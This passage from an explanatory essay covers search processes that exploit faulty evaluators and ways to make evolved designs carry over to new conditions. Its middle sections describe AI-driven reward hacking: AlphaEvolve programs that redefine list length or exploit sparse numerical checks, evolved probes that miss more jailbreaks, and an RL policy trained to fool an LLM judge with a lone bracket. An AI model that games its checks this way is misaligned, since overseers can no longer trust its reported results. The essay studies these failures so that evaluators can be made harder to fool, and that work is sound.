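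The general solution can be simpler than memorising the test cases, because memorising takes more code as tests are added, while the general rule stays the same length. Suppose a task has yes-or-no answers and a search draws random strings of bits. If the correct rule takes 20 bits to write down, about one string in a million contains it. Among strings that in effect answer at random, about one in a thousand will pass 10 tests, so nearly every string that passes is a fluke. Only about one in a billion will pass 30 tests, so strings with the correct rule outnumber the flukes by about a thousand to one.

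This advantage disappears if the tests share a pattern. The rule about alternating food would have passed any number of tests presented in that order. The shared order is the discrete version of an *h* common to every setting.

The parts available to the search also matter. If Thompson had allowed a clock or an external resistor and capacitor, the search might have found a portable design before it found one that relied on obscure timing effects.

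Qi and colleagues suspect that GenProg was unable to write the correct patch for most of its bugs. If so, false repairs were the only ones it could find for those bugs, and its high failure rate doesn't show that false repairs are easier to find than correct ones.

A fair experiment would need a task with a known general solution and a known exploit, both within reach of the search. The experimenter would run the search many times from different starting points and record which one each run found first and how many evaluations it took. They would then block the exploit and count the evaluations needed to find the general solution in a second batch of runs. If the second batch needed many more, the exploit was easier to find. Random sampling could then show whether this was because more candidates used the exploit or because small steps led to it more readily. Repeating the comparison with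 more tests, and with tests that share fewer patterns, would show when the general solution becomes easier to find.

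## Do searches guided by language models, and other search methods, do the same?

Several research groups now use language models in place of random mutation. Their searches also exploit faulty evaluators, sometimes with code that random mutation would almost never produce. A language model can write twenty lines of interdependent code in a single step, whereas random mutation rarely produces a feature that needs several changes at once.

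### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, built by Google DeepMind, searches for computer programs. The user supplies a description of the problem in ordinary language, a simple starting program, and an evaluation function that runs each candidate and scores it. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues write in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) that AlphaEvolve can't modify the evaluation function.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) describe how AlphaEvolve searches in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*. It picks some of the better-scoring programs and shows them to a language model, along with the user's description and advice. The model writes altered versions, the evaluation function scores them, and the best become the parents of the next round. The model stays the same throughout. A run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs.

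This is also an evolutionary search, but the mutations come from a language model, which can write new code that fits the logic of the parent program. The model can also use hints. On one geometric problem, AlphaEvolve's results stayed well short of the best known size until the researchers told it what size was possible. The next run improved immediately and eventually came close to that size.

### A list with a false length

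A mathematician using AlphaEvolve reported that it had "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". The trick relies on an ordinary feature of Python, the language of these programs. An evaluation function normally counts the items in a list by calling the built-in length function, but if a programmer has defined a special kind of list, that function runs whatever code the definition supplies.

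Even if a search can't edit its evaluation function, a candidate can still get a false score, because the function has to handle objects that the candidate made. Suppose the function gives one point for every item in a list. A candidate could return a special list that holds five items but reports a length of 1,000, and the unchanged function would give it 1,000 points.

This is an evaluator exploit. Random mutation would be very unlikely to find it, because the definition, the false number and the returned object all have to be right at once, and a half-finished version would probably crash. A language model's training data presumably includes many customised lists, so the need for useful intermediate steps, which limits what random mutation can reach, gives much less protection here.

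Code like this looks deliberate, but the score alone can't show whether the model was trying to deceive the evaluator, because selection would keep the program whatever led the model to write it. One test would be to ask the model for many variations, with and without a description of the scoring, and count how often it redefines length in each case.

### What the mathematicians reported

Bäuerle and colleagues studied 11 mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe who used AlphaEvolve for three months on research problems they chose. The mathematicians' programming experience ranged from almost none to considerable. Each began with a 45-minute introduction and gave an interview after three or four weeks. The researchers also analysed messages in a shared channel and the records of more than 2,300 experiments, an average of over 200 per person.

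They call reward hacking a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments. In machine learning, the term covers both misspecified measures and evaluator exploits. Some programs, for example, returned an unexpected type of data that made the evaluation function wrongly give a high score. They base "frequent" on interviews, messages and the team's own experience, not on a count of cases.

The AlphaEvolve team listed the kinds of exploit it already knew about and used the list to instruct a *critique agent*, a language model that reads a proposed experiment before it starts and points out weaknesses. Bäuerle and colleagues found the agent effective at catching common exploits. The user could also run the starting program and the evaluation function in a quick local test.

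Exploits still commonly appeared during the search. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". This is unsurprising, because the critique agent checks one set-up for familiar faults, while the search then tests thousands of programs against it. Participants learned to start with a short run, look at what the best programs had constructed, correct the evaluation function and start again, leaving longer runs until later.

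The Google DeepMind researchers did not compare experiments with and without the critique agent, so the study doesn't show how many exploits the agent prevented. They acknowledge that they have limited evidence that their tools are effective.

Some participants had to decide, as Layzell did with his amplitude reward, whether to reward partial progress. One was looking for a small set of planes that would cut every edge of a shape. AlphaEvolve made no progress when only complete solutions counted, so the participant considered rewarding sets that cut most of the edges. But the participant pointed out that a set that cuts 99% of them may look nothing like one that cuts them all. A team member suggested a large penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could move through partial solutions but still favour complete ones.

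### Numerical checks with gaps

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They report a "cheating phenomenon", in which it exploited faults in the set-up instead of solving the problem. One cause was that the evaluator tested a condition only at selected points. For example, if a function must never be negative and the evaluator checks it at a thousand points, the function can still dip below zero between them.

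The first problem they tried went wrong in a similar way. The goal was to find how strongly a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself, relative to its total area. Other mathematicians had already proved that the answer is at most 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the areas numerically.

A numerical estimate of the area under a curve depends on the points at which the curve is sampled. For example, a curve might be zero between 0 and 1 except for 100 spikes of height 1, each 0.00001 wide. The true area under it is 0.001, but a program that averages the curve's height at 100 points will estimate an area of 1 if all the points fall on spikes.

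AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the numerical method and scored better than the proven limit allows, which made the fault obvious. On a problem with no known limit, the same exploit might have been mistaken for a discovery until somebody checked the area by another method.

The researchers say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only functions made of flat steps of fixed width. A computer can calculate the relevant areas exactly for such functions. They had used this restriction on several related problems, where AlphaEvolve improved on the published results.

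A numerical score can also be a starting point for a proof. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. Its calculated coordinates allowed a tiny overlap, so the researchers proved that an exact arrangement exists nearby.

### One problem size or every size

The 593 spheres solve one problem in one number of dimensions, and nobody needs the solution to work in any other. Georgiev and colleagues found most such results in what they call search mode. In this mode, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that are themselves small search procedures. Each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and its score is the quality of the best object it finds.

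The winning programs may be very specific to their setting. For example, a program that makes small adjustments to a nearly finished arrangement might be useless at the start of the same run. This does no harm, because the researchers keep the arrangement and can check it without the program.

In generalizer mode, by contrast, the result is the program itself, which is meant to solve the problem at any size. The evaluator scores it on a range of sizes. The researchers tried both modes on a problem about thin triangles that point in different directions. The aim is to slide the triangles sideways so that they overlap and together cover as little area as possible.

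In search mode, AlphaEvolve beat a published construction for particular numbers of triangles after five to ten rounds. In generalizer mode, its first programs fell short of that construction, especially as the number of triangles grew. The researchers then gave it the published method as a hint. That method requires the number of triangles to be a power of two. AlphaEvolve extended it to other numbers, but the area jumped near the powers of two. With one triangle more than a power of two, the program placed the extra triangle far from the others. A further instruction reduced the jumps.

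The evaluator had scored these programs on their average performance over small and large sizes, which can hide a weakness at a few sizes. Another program reproduced a known general construction across a wide range of prime numbers. It also improved on the construction slightly, but only for small primes, using small tricks that happened to work there.

Some of the general results are much more secure. One problem takes place on a finite three-dimensional grid with *p* points along each side, where *p* is a prime number and lines wrap around at the edges. It asks for the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a set of size

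*p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8

for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. With *p* = 5, the set contains 53 of the 125 points. Two other AI systems then produced a proof and put it into a form that a computer could check. A proof of this kind covers primes that the evaluator never tried.

Georgiev and colleagues also found that showing AlphaEvolve less could help when they wanted a general program. They showed it earlier solutions only for small sizes, which seemed to encourage more fundamental ideas.

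### About 2,500 probes for Gemini

A monitoring probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to flag prompts that look harmful. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, wanted probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave AlphaEvolve a simple probe design, and it generated and tested about 2,500 alternatives. Each design's score was a weighted combination of its error rates on several sets of prompts.

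The researchers left two sets out of the score, one of jailbreaks (attacks reworded or altered to get past safeguards) and one of very long harmless prompts. The table compares the starting design with two evolved ones on test prompts that neither training nor the search had used.

| Result on test prompts | Starting design | Early evolved design | Final evolved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
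| Long harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 0.0% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Long attacks missed | 87.9% | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 42.3% | 11.3% |
| Attacks hidden in a story missed | 43.4% | 28.1% | 27.6% |
| Weighted test error | 3.5% | 2.9% | 2.5% |

The final design was better overall, and Kramár and colleagues estimate that the search closed about half the gap between the starting design and the best possible probe. The search also arrived at an idea they had developed separately, that of using the strongest warning sign in a prompt instead of an average. An average dilutes a short attack buried in a million words of harmless text, so there is good reason to expect this idea to work beyond the prompts used in the search.

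However, the evolved designs did worse than the starting design on both sets left out of the score. The result for long harmless prompts is partly a side effect of a real improvement, because the starting design missed most long attacks and so probably rarely flagged long prompts of any kind. The jailbreak result is harder to excuse, and the combined error doesn't reveal it. The uncertainty in these figures is wide, but a rise from 2.4% to 42.3% is too large to dismiss as a rounding difference.

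The gains on test prompts were also smaller than the gains in the search's own scores. The same design can do better or worse depending on the random numbers used to start its training. Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early improvement came mostly from selecting lucky training runs. They reduced the problem by training each design several times before scoring it.

They also used AlphaEvolve to improve a prompt that generates jailbreaks for testing their defences. In early runs, some of the jailbreaks were so long that they crashed the servers. The evaluator counted a missing response as a successful attack, much as GenProg's test code had counted a crashed script as a pass. Counting a missing response as a failed attack reduced the problem.

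Late in the probe search, the best programs contained puzzling comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". The researchers suspect the cause was one of the prompts, which had asked the model for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of.

Kramár and colleagues advise starting with a small run and checking the results on measures that the search isn't optimising. If those measures improve less than the score, the designer should find out why before starting a larger run. They also recommend making the evaluator as robust as possible, because they found that surprising failures were common.

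### How often the best program is an exploit

Users' reports are little help in estimating how often a search ends with an exploit. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, examined 600 logged runs of three systems similar to AlphaEvolve, with 40 runs for each system on each of five tasks. Where the records weren't enough, they reran the best programs and checked directly whether the programs did the job.

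| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling database transactions | a schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Planning a data broadcast | a plan that delivered no data | 2 of 113 |
| Planning a data broadcast | a plan that misreported its own price | 2 of 113 |
| Serving a language model | a server that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
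| Packing circles in a square | nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Placing points in a triangle | nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

The last two evaluators checked that each output was valid before scoring it. The other three had gaps, and the rate varied from about 2% to 18%.

Even a low rate of exploits matters if researchers report only the best result. If each run has a 2.5% chance of ending in the scheduling exploit, the chance that at least one run in a batch of 40 does so is about 64%. In Oved and colleagues' data, the exploit appeared in two of the three batches. One system appeared to do 5.06 times as well as a language model that wrote each program from scratch, with no evolution. After the researchers removed the exploit, that ratio fell to 1.02.

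Selection had spread the exploit through the population as well. In the worst scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used it.

The misreported prices resemble the list with a false length because in both cases the evaluator took a fact it needed for the score from the candidate. The broadcast evaluator calculated the cost from network data that came with the candidate's plan, instead of its own copy. Running the plan again gave the same false price, so the researchers had to compare the plan's data with the real network.

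The choice of language model may also matter. With a different model, none of 118 winning schedules used the exploit, but the difference between 0 in 118 and 3 in 120 could easily be due to chance.

### Reinforcement learning against a faulty judge

Reinforcement learning trains a single *policy*, the system that chooses an action or writes an answer, rather than a population of candidates. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so if the program that gives the rewards has a fault, the policy can learn to exploit it.

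Designers of training environments now expect this. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a smartphone on which AI systems carry out tasks such as sending messages and booking cabs. Its verifier compares every action that changes something on the phone with a list of required actions. Items such as identification numbers must match exactly, but a language model judges free text, because many different messages could complete the task. The designers added checks against attempts to manipulate that judgement.

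In a test on 450 hand-labelled attempts, the verifier was right 99% of the time when it accepted an attempt. A language model judging whole attempts without the fixed rules was right only 53% of the time, so training with it could have rewarded nearly as many failures as successes.

Even 99% accuracy in a verifier doesn't show how a policy will behave after training against it, because the policy can come to specialise in the 1% of cases the verifier gets wrong. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether an experimenter can predict which fault the policy will exploit first. They trained a small language model to solve mathematics problems, with a second language model judging whether its answers were correct. Some judges accepted a lone opening bracket as a correct answer, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them.

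Their prediction multiplies two rates that they measured before training:

exposure = *N* × *p* × *a*

*N* is the number of answers in each training step (256 here), *p* is the share of answers that use a given trick, and *a* is the share of those that the judge accepts. Suppose 4% of answers are a lone bracket and the judge accepts half of them. The exposure is then 256 × 0.04 × 0.5, or about 5 rewards per step. A trick that the judge always accepts, but that appears in only 0.3% of answers, gets about 0.8 rewards per step. The policy should therefore learn the bracket first, even though the other trick is more reliable.

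The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first trick it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but was the one the judge accepted most often in only six. In five of the 12, it was neither the most common trick nor the most often accepted. Six further tests used just two tricks each, chosen so that exposure and one of the separate rates gave different predictions, and the prediction based on exposure was correct in all six.

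A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. The more accurate judge accepted a lone bracket as an answer 63% of the time, compared with 13% for the other.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method generates eight answers to each problem and rewards each one relative to the other seven. When the judge accepts a share *q* of the answers in a group, an accepted answer counts for

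√(7(1 − *q*) / 8*q*)

A trick is worth far more when honest attempts usually fail. On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers at first, which gives a trick a value of 1.87. On easy problems they accepted about 64%, which gives it a value of 0.70.

In two runs, the researchers made the judge reject the trick that had worked before. The policy exploited a different trick instead, only 10 or 20 training steps later than it had exploited the first.

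The small model used these tricks on its own in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues first trained it on examples of them. In three comparison runs without those examples, it never learned to exploit the judge. The study is good evidence about which known trick wins, but it can't show how often a policy would develop one unaided or whether a larger model would behave the same way.

### What is common and what depends on the method

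In every method here, including independent sampling with no evolution, an exploit can spread only if the search produces it and the evaluator rewards it. A candidate's score doesn't show how it was earned, which is the same difficulty the *g* + *h* model describes. The methods differ in how they produce new candidates and in how many times an exploit must succeed before it takes over.

| Method | Source of new candidates | What an exploit usually needs | Where the exploit remains |
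|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | a fresh attempt each time | one high score | in the chosen candidate |
| Evolution with random mutation | small changes to earlier winners | partial versions that already score | in the population |
| Evolution guided by a language model | rewritten versions of earlier winners | one working version | in the population and the examples shown to the model |
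| Reinforcement learning | the policy's current behaviour | many rewarded attempts | in the policy itself |

In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, a trick had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by the time they counted it as exploited. A search like AlphaEvolve can keep a program after a single high score and immediately use it as a parent. Rare exploits are therefore a greater danger to evolutionary search than to reinforcement learning, which is more likely to pick up tricks the policy already uses fairly often.

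A designer can delete an evolved program that exploits its evaluator and then correct the evaluator, and the language model that wrote the program is unchanged. But a policy that has learned to exploit its judge will still do so after training ends, so the designer has to retrain it or return to an earlier version.

Most reported failures in searches guided by language models are evaluator exploits, which are easy to recognise once someone inspects the program. Location-specific solutions are harder to notice because the program works on the cases the evaluator tested. The probe that missed more jailbreaks and the triangle program that did poorly just above powers of two both looked like improvements on average. The researchers found the weaknesses by examining results for particular kinds of prompt and particular sizes.

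## Does scoring candidates under varied conditions make solutions carry over?

An engineer could rule out the string 01011 on the five-switch board by scoring every candidate with the motor running and again with it off, then averaging the two scores. That string scores 8 with the motor running and 5 with it off, so its average of 6.5 is lower than that of 11110, which scores 8 both times. This method changes the evaluation conditions but keeps the same fitness function.

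The method works here because the engineer thought to vary whether the motor was running. If they had measured each board at ten room temperatures, always with the motor running, both strings would still have averaged 8.

### Ten chips at once

After evolving his tone circuit, Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten FPGAs of the same model, taken from separate batches so that they differed as much as possible. Peltier devices would hold the chips at different temperatures, and the supply voltages would cover the permitted range. Each candidate's score would depend on how well it worked under all these conditions.

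Thompson was optimistic because the tone circuit had worked across the whole range of temperatures in which it evolved, and the population had adapted quickly to a new region of the chip. He thought evolution could be made to find a general solution more easily than a specialised one, but he was not certain of success because no search could try every combination of conditions.

His own figures show what the plan would cost. With 50 candidates, 5,000 generations and 5 seconds per measurement, the measurements take

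50 × 5,000 × 5 = 1,250,000 seconds

or about 14.5 days. Testing each candidate under ten conditions in turn would take about 145 days. If ten chips test the same candidate simultaneously, a generation still takes 250 seconds and the run still takes about 14.5 days. The extra cost is mainly in equipment, since each chip needs its own temperature control and measuring circuit.

Covering every combination of conditions takes far longer. Gordon and Bentley list seven conditions that affected the tone circuit, including the electrical load on its output. Testing only the two extremes of each would mean 2⁷, or 128, combinations. One chip would need about five years to work through them at Thompson's speed, so ten chips can only sample them.

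Splitting the candidates evenly among ten chips would cut the search from 14.5 days to about a day and a half, but it would work only if the chips were interchangeable. Otherwise, a circuit might outscore its rivals just because it was tested on a chip that suited it. Whitley and colleagues, who use modern chips, say they can't divide the work this way among chips of the same model.

### The Evolvatron

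Thompson later built equipment of this kind, which he called the Evolvatron, and described the method in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). According to Gordon and Bentley, he took the final population from the tone experiment and evolved it further on five FPGAs, which he kept at the limits of the conditions in which the circuit was supposed to work. They report that "a level of robustness" evolved in four out of five cases, but they don't define a case or say how much performance varied between the chips.

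The search also started with a population that could already do the task on one chip. The result is therefore evidence that varied conditions can make an existing design more robust, but weaker evidence that a search starting from random circuits would find a robust design.

Thompson and Layzell published *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* two years later, in 2000. Student slides from the University of São Paulo (Silva and Floriano, 2009, *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*) summarise the experiment. The task and circuit size were the same as before, but the equipment tested every candidate on four FPGAs at once.

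This search kept only one circuit at a time. The program made three random changes to it, each altering one of the ten selector switches in a randomly chosen cell, and undid them if the score fell. The score on each chip *c* was

*E*_c = | *I*₁ − *I*₁₀ | / 2*T* − *P*_c

where *I*₁ and *I*₁₀ are the summed integrator readings for the two tones, as in the original experiment, and *T* is the number of test tones. *P*_c is a penalty for an output that keeps switching during a steady tone. The fitness was the lowest of the four scores:

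fitness = min(*E*₁, *E*₂, *E*₃, *E*₄)

Scoring circuits by their minimum across several chips can favour a different circuit from scoring them by their average. Suppose one circuit scores 1 on three chips and 0 on the fourth, while another scores 0.7 on all four. The first has the higher average, 0.75 to 0.7, but it fails completely on one chip, so the second has the higher minimum, 0.7 to 0. However, when the minimum is used, improving a circuit only on its three better chips doesn't raise its score, so useful intermediate steps may go unrewarded.

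Silva and Floriano say that the resulting circuit worked almost perfectly and kept working when the temperature changed, though nobody could explain exactly how it worked. They give no temperatures or scores, and their student slides are weak evidence for the details of someone else's experiment.

The experiment also differed from the original in letting the search synchronise each cell with a clock, which the original circuit lacked. This alone could have made the circuit more portable, because a clock supplies timing that doesn't depend on stray delays in a particular chip. Silva and Floriano's diagram of the circuit has a symbol for clocked storage elements, which suggests that evolution used some. To separate the clock's effect from that of using several chips, an experimenter would need to run the search on one chip and on four, with and without the clock in each case.

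Neither Gordon and Bentley nor Silva and Floriano report testing a circuit on a chip that wasn't used in the search. Good results on the four or five chips used for scoring therefore can't show how well the circuit would work on a new chip.

Even a successful test on new chips would leave some doubt. If a circuit failed on a quarter of all chips of that model, it would still work on all ten of ten randomly chosen chips about 6% of the time. A manufacturer who needed to be confident that the circuit worked on 99% of chips would have to test hundreds.

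### Varying the inputs

Gordon and Bentley contrast Thompson's result with a less successful experiment. Miller and Thomson tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers, a task with 64 possible inputs. The search did not find a general solution when they scored candidates on a fixed selection of these inputs, or when they then drew a new random selection for every generation.

Gordon and Bentley suggest that evolution retained little of its earlier progress on this problem. A circuit selected for its answers to one set of inputs could lose some of those answers while the search was testing other inputs.

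The difference probably depends on how well the result of one test predicts the result of another. A circuit that works at 30°C is likely to work at 31°C too, because its physical properties change gradually, but getting 3 × 5 right is little evidence that a circuit will get 6 × 7 right. This explanation fits a study that Gordon and Bentley cite, in which Imamura, Foster and Krings found incomplete testing especially troublesome when every input carried the same amount of information about the task.

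Miller and Thomson had more success with square roots. They evolved some acceptable circuits using an incomplete set of inputs when the missing cases mainly tested the least significant digits. Errors there changed the answer only slightly, so an approximate circuit was still useful.

### Other places and missing parts

Researchers at Sussex returned to the problem of position on transistor arrays, chips on which a program can set the size and connections of individual transistors. In *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers*, Garvie, Flascher and colleagues used a 16 by 16 array to control a small wheeled robot. In some experiments they evolved circuits to work in several areas of the array instead of just one.

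This directly addresses the loss Thompson saw when he moved his tone circuit, though like his test it is limited to a single chip.

A designer can also vary which components work. *Evolutionary Synthesis of Failure-Resilient Analog Circuits* (2022), from the University of Ljubljana, reports evolving circuits that calculate square roots and natural logarithms and tolerate a component failure.

### Scoring in simulation and on hardware

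Adrian Stoica's group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had seen solutions evolved in a simulator fail on the chip, and vice versa. In 2000 the group proposed *mixtrinsic evolution*, which uses both in the same search.

In *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation*, Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues describe two ways to score candidates using both a simulator and a chip. The program can test every candidate on both and combine the scores, or it can randomly assign each candidate to one of them in each generation. With random assignment, a design that works on only one may survive for a while, but it will eventually get a bad score on the other.

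The random version needs fewer measurements because the program makes just one per candidate in each generation. If each place has a 50% chance of being used, a design that works only in the simulator has about a one in a thousand chance of going ten generations without being tested on the chip.

A circuit that works both in the simulator and on one chip can't depend on an error in the simulator or on a property of the chip that the simulator leaves out, though it may still fail on other chips. Stoica's group later extended the method to mixtures of simulations, including models of different manufacturing processes.

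Conditions other than temperature and manufacture also need to vary. Stoica and colleagues give examples of logic gates that behaved correctly in their original tests but failed in ordinary use.

| Evolved gate | Conditions during the search | What happened under other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OR | each pair of inputs once, in a fixed order | the output fell very slowly after some changes of input |
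| AND | no test of its ability to drive other gates | the output voltage degraded when it drove a copy of itself |
| NAND | inputs that changed within microseconds | the output was wrong over a period of seconds |

Some of the fast gates relied on stored electric charge. They gave the right answer if their inputs changed before the charge leaked away, and no test had lasted long enough to expose the problem. Testing only slow signals produced slow gates instead.

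Human designers assume that a logic gate will accept its inputs in any order, drive other gates and hold its output as long as needed. Stoica and colleagues therefore tested gates over more than one timescale and with a sequence of seven input pairs, which included every change that mattered.

They also replaced some tests with a rule that circuit inputs could connect only to transistors' control terminals, which draw almost no current. This made each gate easy for another gate to drive and cut the time needed to evolve gates that worked in chains by almost a factor of ten.

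The main example was a six-transistor gate that switches between two logical functions when the supply voltage changes. The search tested it in simulation for 1.5 seconds, applying the restriction on inputs and covering all the relevant input changes. The gate was then manufactured, and measurements on the silicon agreed well with the simulation.

The search used only one temperature and the nominal supply voltages, but in later tests the gate also worked at −20°C and 200°C and with the supply 10% above or below nominal. Most of the group's other circuits evolved under partial testing also passed such tests.

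Designers don't have to vary a condition during evolution if a circuit's structure already makes it insensitive to that condition, but they do have to check that it is insensitive. Stoica and colleagues say that nobody can reliably assume anything about an evolved circuit's performance outside the points tested during evolution.

### How much noise to add to a simulated robot

Robot designers have a stronger reason than circuit designers to use simulation, because a physical robot is slow to test and can damage itself. In *Noise and the Reality Gap* (1995), Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey studied how much random variation such a simulation needs. They built a simulation of the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, from measurements of its movements and sensors. They evolved neural networks to avoid obstacles or seek light, then ran the networks on the real robot.

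"Noise and the Reality Gap" (Jakobi et al., 1995) compared robot-control networks evolved in simulation with three levels of random noise in the sensors and motors: none, the amount measured on the real robot, and twice that amount. Behaviour transferred best to the real robot with the measured amount. Without noise, a network could rely on sensor readings more exact than the real robot would supply. With twice the real noise, it could rely on random disturbances that the real robot didn't have enough of.

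Evolved solutions can come to depend on noise, just as they can on any other incidental feature of a simulation. For example, a simulated robot might escape from corners because random jolts keep turning it, then get stuck in reality because the jolts there are too weak.

Garvie and colleagues used the same approach 25 years later. They measured how fast their robot moved for different motor signals and how its distance sensors responded at many angles and ranges, then added noise to the simulation at the measured levels. They simulated only the robot and its surroundings, and used the real transistor array throughout. The controllers transferred to the physical robot without trouble, even though its camera supplied only ten low-resolution images a second.

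Matching the noise takes careful measurement, which gets harder as the robot and its surroundings become more complicated. In 1997 Jakobi proposed a way to build a simulation that could be inaccurate in most respects. The designer decides which features of the real world the robot should use and models those reasonably well. The designer then varies everything else at random from trial to trial, so much that no controller can score well consistently by relying on it. The chosen features also vary slightly, so that controllers can tolerate small errors in the model.

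A designer following this rule would change a corridor's length in each trial to keep a robot from relying on the exact length, just as shuffling the food and poison stopped networks from relying on their order.

Jakobi tested the idea with a Khepera robot that had to detect a light on one side of a corridor, remember the side, and turn that way at a junction. In another experiment, a camera on an overhead frame had to move towards a triangle and not a square. Both simulations were deliberately crude, but controllers that scored consistently well in them also worked reliably in the real world.

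This probably doesn't contradict the earlier result that too much noise is harmful, because the doubled noise in 1995 was present in every trial, so controllers could rely on it. A designer following the later rule would also vary the amount of noise to prevent this.

### Predicting which behaviours will transfer

Jakobi's rule requires the designer to know which features a robot should use. In *The Transferability Approach* (2013), Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux presented a method that learns from a few physical tests instead. They suspected that the highest-scoring behaviours in simulation often score well because they exploit what the simulator models badly.

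Their search therefore has two main objectives, the score in simulation and an estimate of how closely the real robot would reproduce the simulated behaviour. From time to time, the program selects a controller to test on the real robot and measures the difference between its real and simulated behaviour. It uses these measurements to predict the difference for similar, untested behaviours. The search can then avoid types of behaviour that the simulator gets wrong.

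The result is a set of compromises between simulated performance and expected transfer. They might range from a fast gait with a large predicted difference between simulation and reality to a slower gait that the simulator predicts accurately.

Koos and colleagues tried this on a navigation task with a small wheeled robot and a walking task with a four-legged robot. In both tasks, they found effective controllers that transferred well after about ten experiments on the physical robot. Scoring every candidate on the robot would have taken thousands.

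The physical tests include all the conditions that matter, so the method does not need a list of them. But those tests take place in one laboratory, usually on one robot. A gait that depends on the grip of the laboratory floor will perform the same in simulation and reality if the simulated floor has the same grip. The method also steers the search away from any behaviour that the simulator models badly, including some that might work very well in reality.

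### Domain randomisation

Roboticists now usually call Jakobi's approach *domain randomisation*. They typically train a neural network in a simulator whose lighting, friction, masses, delays or other properties change at random from one episode to the next. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning or training on labelled images rather than evolutionary search. It also aims to stop the system from relying on anything that is constant in the simulator but not in the world.

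Josh Tobin and colleagues popularised the term "domain randomisation" in 2017. They trained a network to locate objects on a table using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. The simulated images did not have to look real because they varied so much that a real image was just another variation.

OpenAI measured the effect on a robot hand in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018). The hand had to turn a block to one requested position after another without dropping it, up to a limit of 50. The median number of consecutive successes on the real hand was 13 when training included all the randomisations and 0 when it included none. This is unusually direct evidence for the method because it compares training with and without the variation on the same physical task.

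Training with all the randomisations took about 100 years of simulated experience, compared with about 3 years to reach similar performance in an unchanging simulator. This was feasible because the researchers ran thousands of simulations in parallel, much as Thompson planned to do with ten chips.

In a later project, a similar hand manipulated a Rubik's cube. During training, the program automatically widened the range of each randomised property whenever the policy performed well enough. The training carried over to a real hand but did not make it reliable, as the hand completed 60% of attempts that needed 15 turns of the cube's faces and only 20% of those that needed 26.

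*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey by Elie Aljalbout and colleagues, lists domain randomisation among the main techniques that have helped robots transfer from simulation to the real world, along with adjusting the simulator to match real measurements and training on a mixture of simulated and real data. Randomisation is now standard, and designers often combine it with other techniques. Despite these techniques, the survey describes the reality gap as one of the most pressing challenges in robotics.

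### What varied conditions can't exclude

Solutions can still depend on any feature that stays the same in every test, like the shared power supply in the earlier averaging example. Varying the transistors, for instance, would not have eliminated Layzell's NOT gate, which needed an oscilloscope to work.

Ten chips on one bench may share measuring equipment, the program that loads their circuits and the surrounding radio signals. A designer who varies temperature, voltage and manufacturing batch can easily forget to vary these too.

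Too much variation can remove useful solutions. Suppose a walking robot has a fast gait that scores 10 on a dry floor and 0 on a wet one, and a slow gait that scores 4 on both. If the floor is wet in a share *w* of the tests, the fast gait averages 10(1 − *w*). When *w* is above 0.6, that average falls below 4, and the search can discard the fast gait even though it is better on dry floors.

| Share of wet floors | Fast gait, average | Slow gait, average | Chosen by average | Chosen by worst case |
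|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 4 | fast | fast |
| 10% | 9 | 4 | fast | slow |
| 70% | 3 | 4 | slow | slow |

If 70% of the tests in a search have wet floors but the robot will meet them only 10% of the time, scoring by the average selects the slow gait and loses more than half the available performance. Scoring by the worst case selects the slow gait if any test has a wet floor. That could be the right choice if a fall would destroy the robot, but a poor one if the robot can get up again.

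A system that can recognise its current conditions may avoid the compromise. A robot that detects its feet slipping could switch from the fast gait to the slow one. The network controlling OpenAI's robotic hand had memory, so it could estimate properties such as friction from the first few movements. A fixed circuit like Thompson's can't make comparable adjustments unless a mechanism for them evolves.

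Another way to avoid the compromise is to redesign the circuit after conditions change, so that it needs to work only in its present conditions. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes this approach for electronics on missions that may encounter temperatures below −220°C or above 470°C. Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues (2004), in *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery*, tested it on a reconfigurable chip and recovered the chip's function at temperatures up to 280°C. However, the device has to carry the search equipment and score candidates reliably while its own electronics are under stress.

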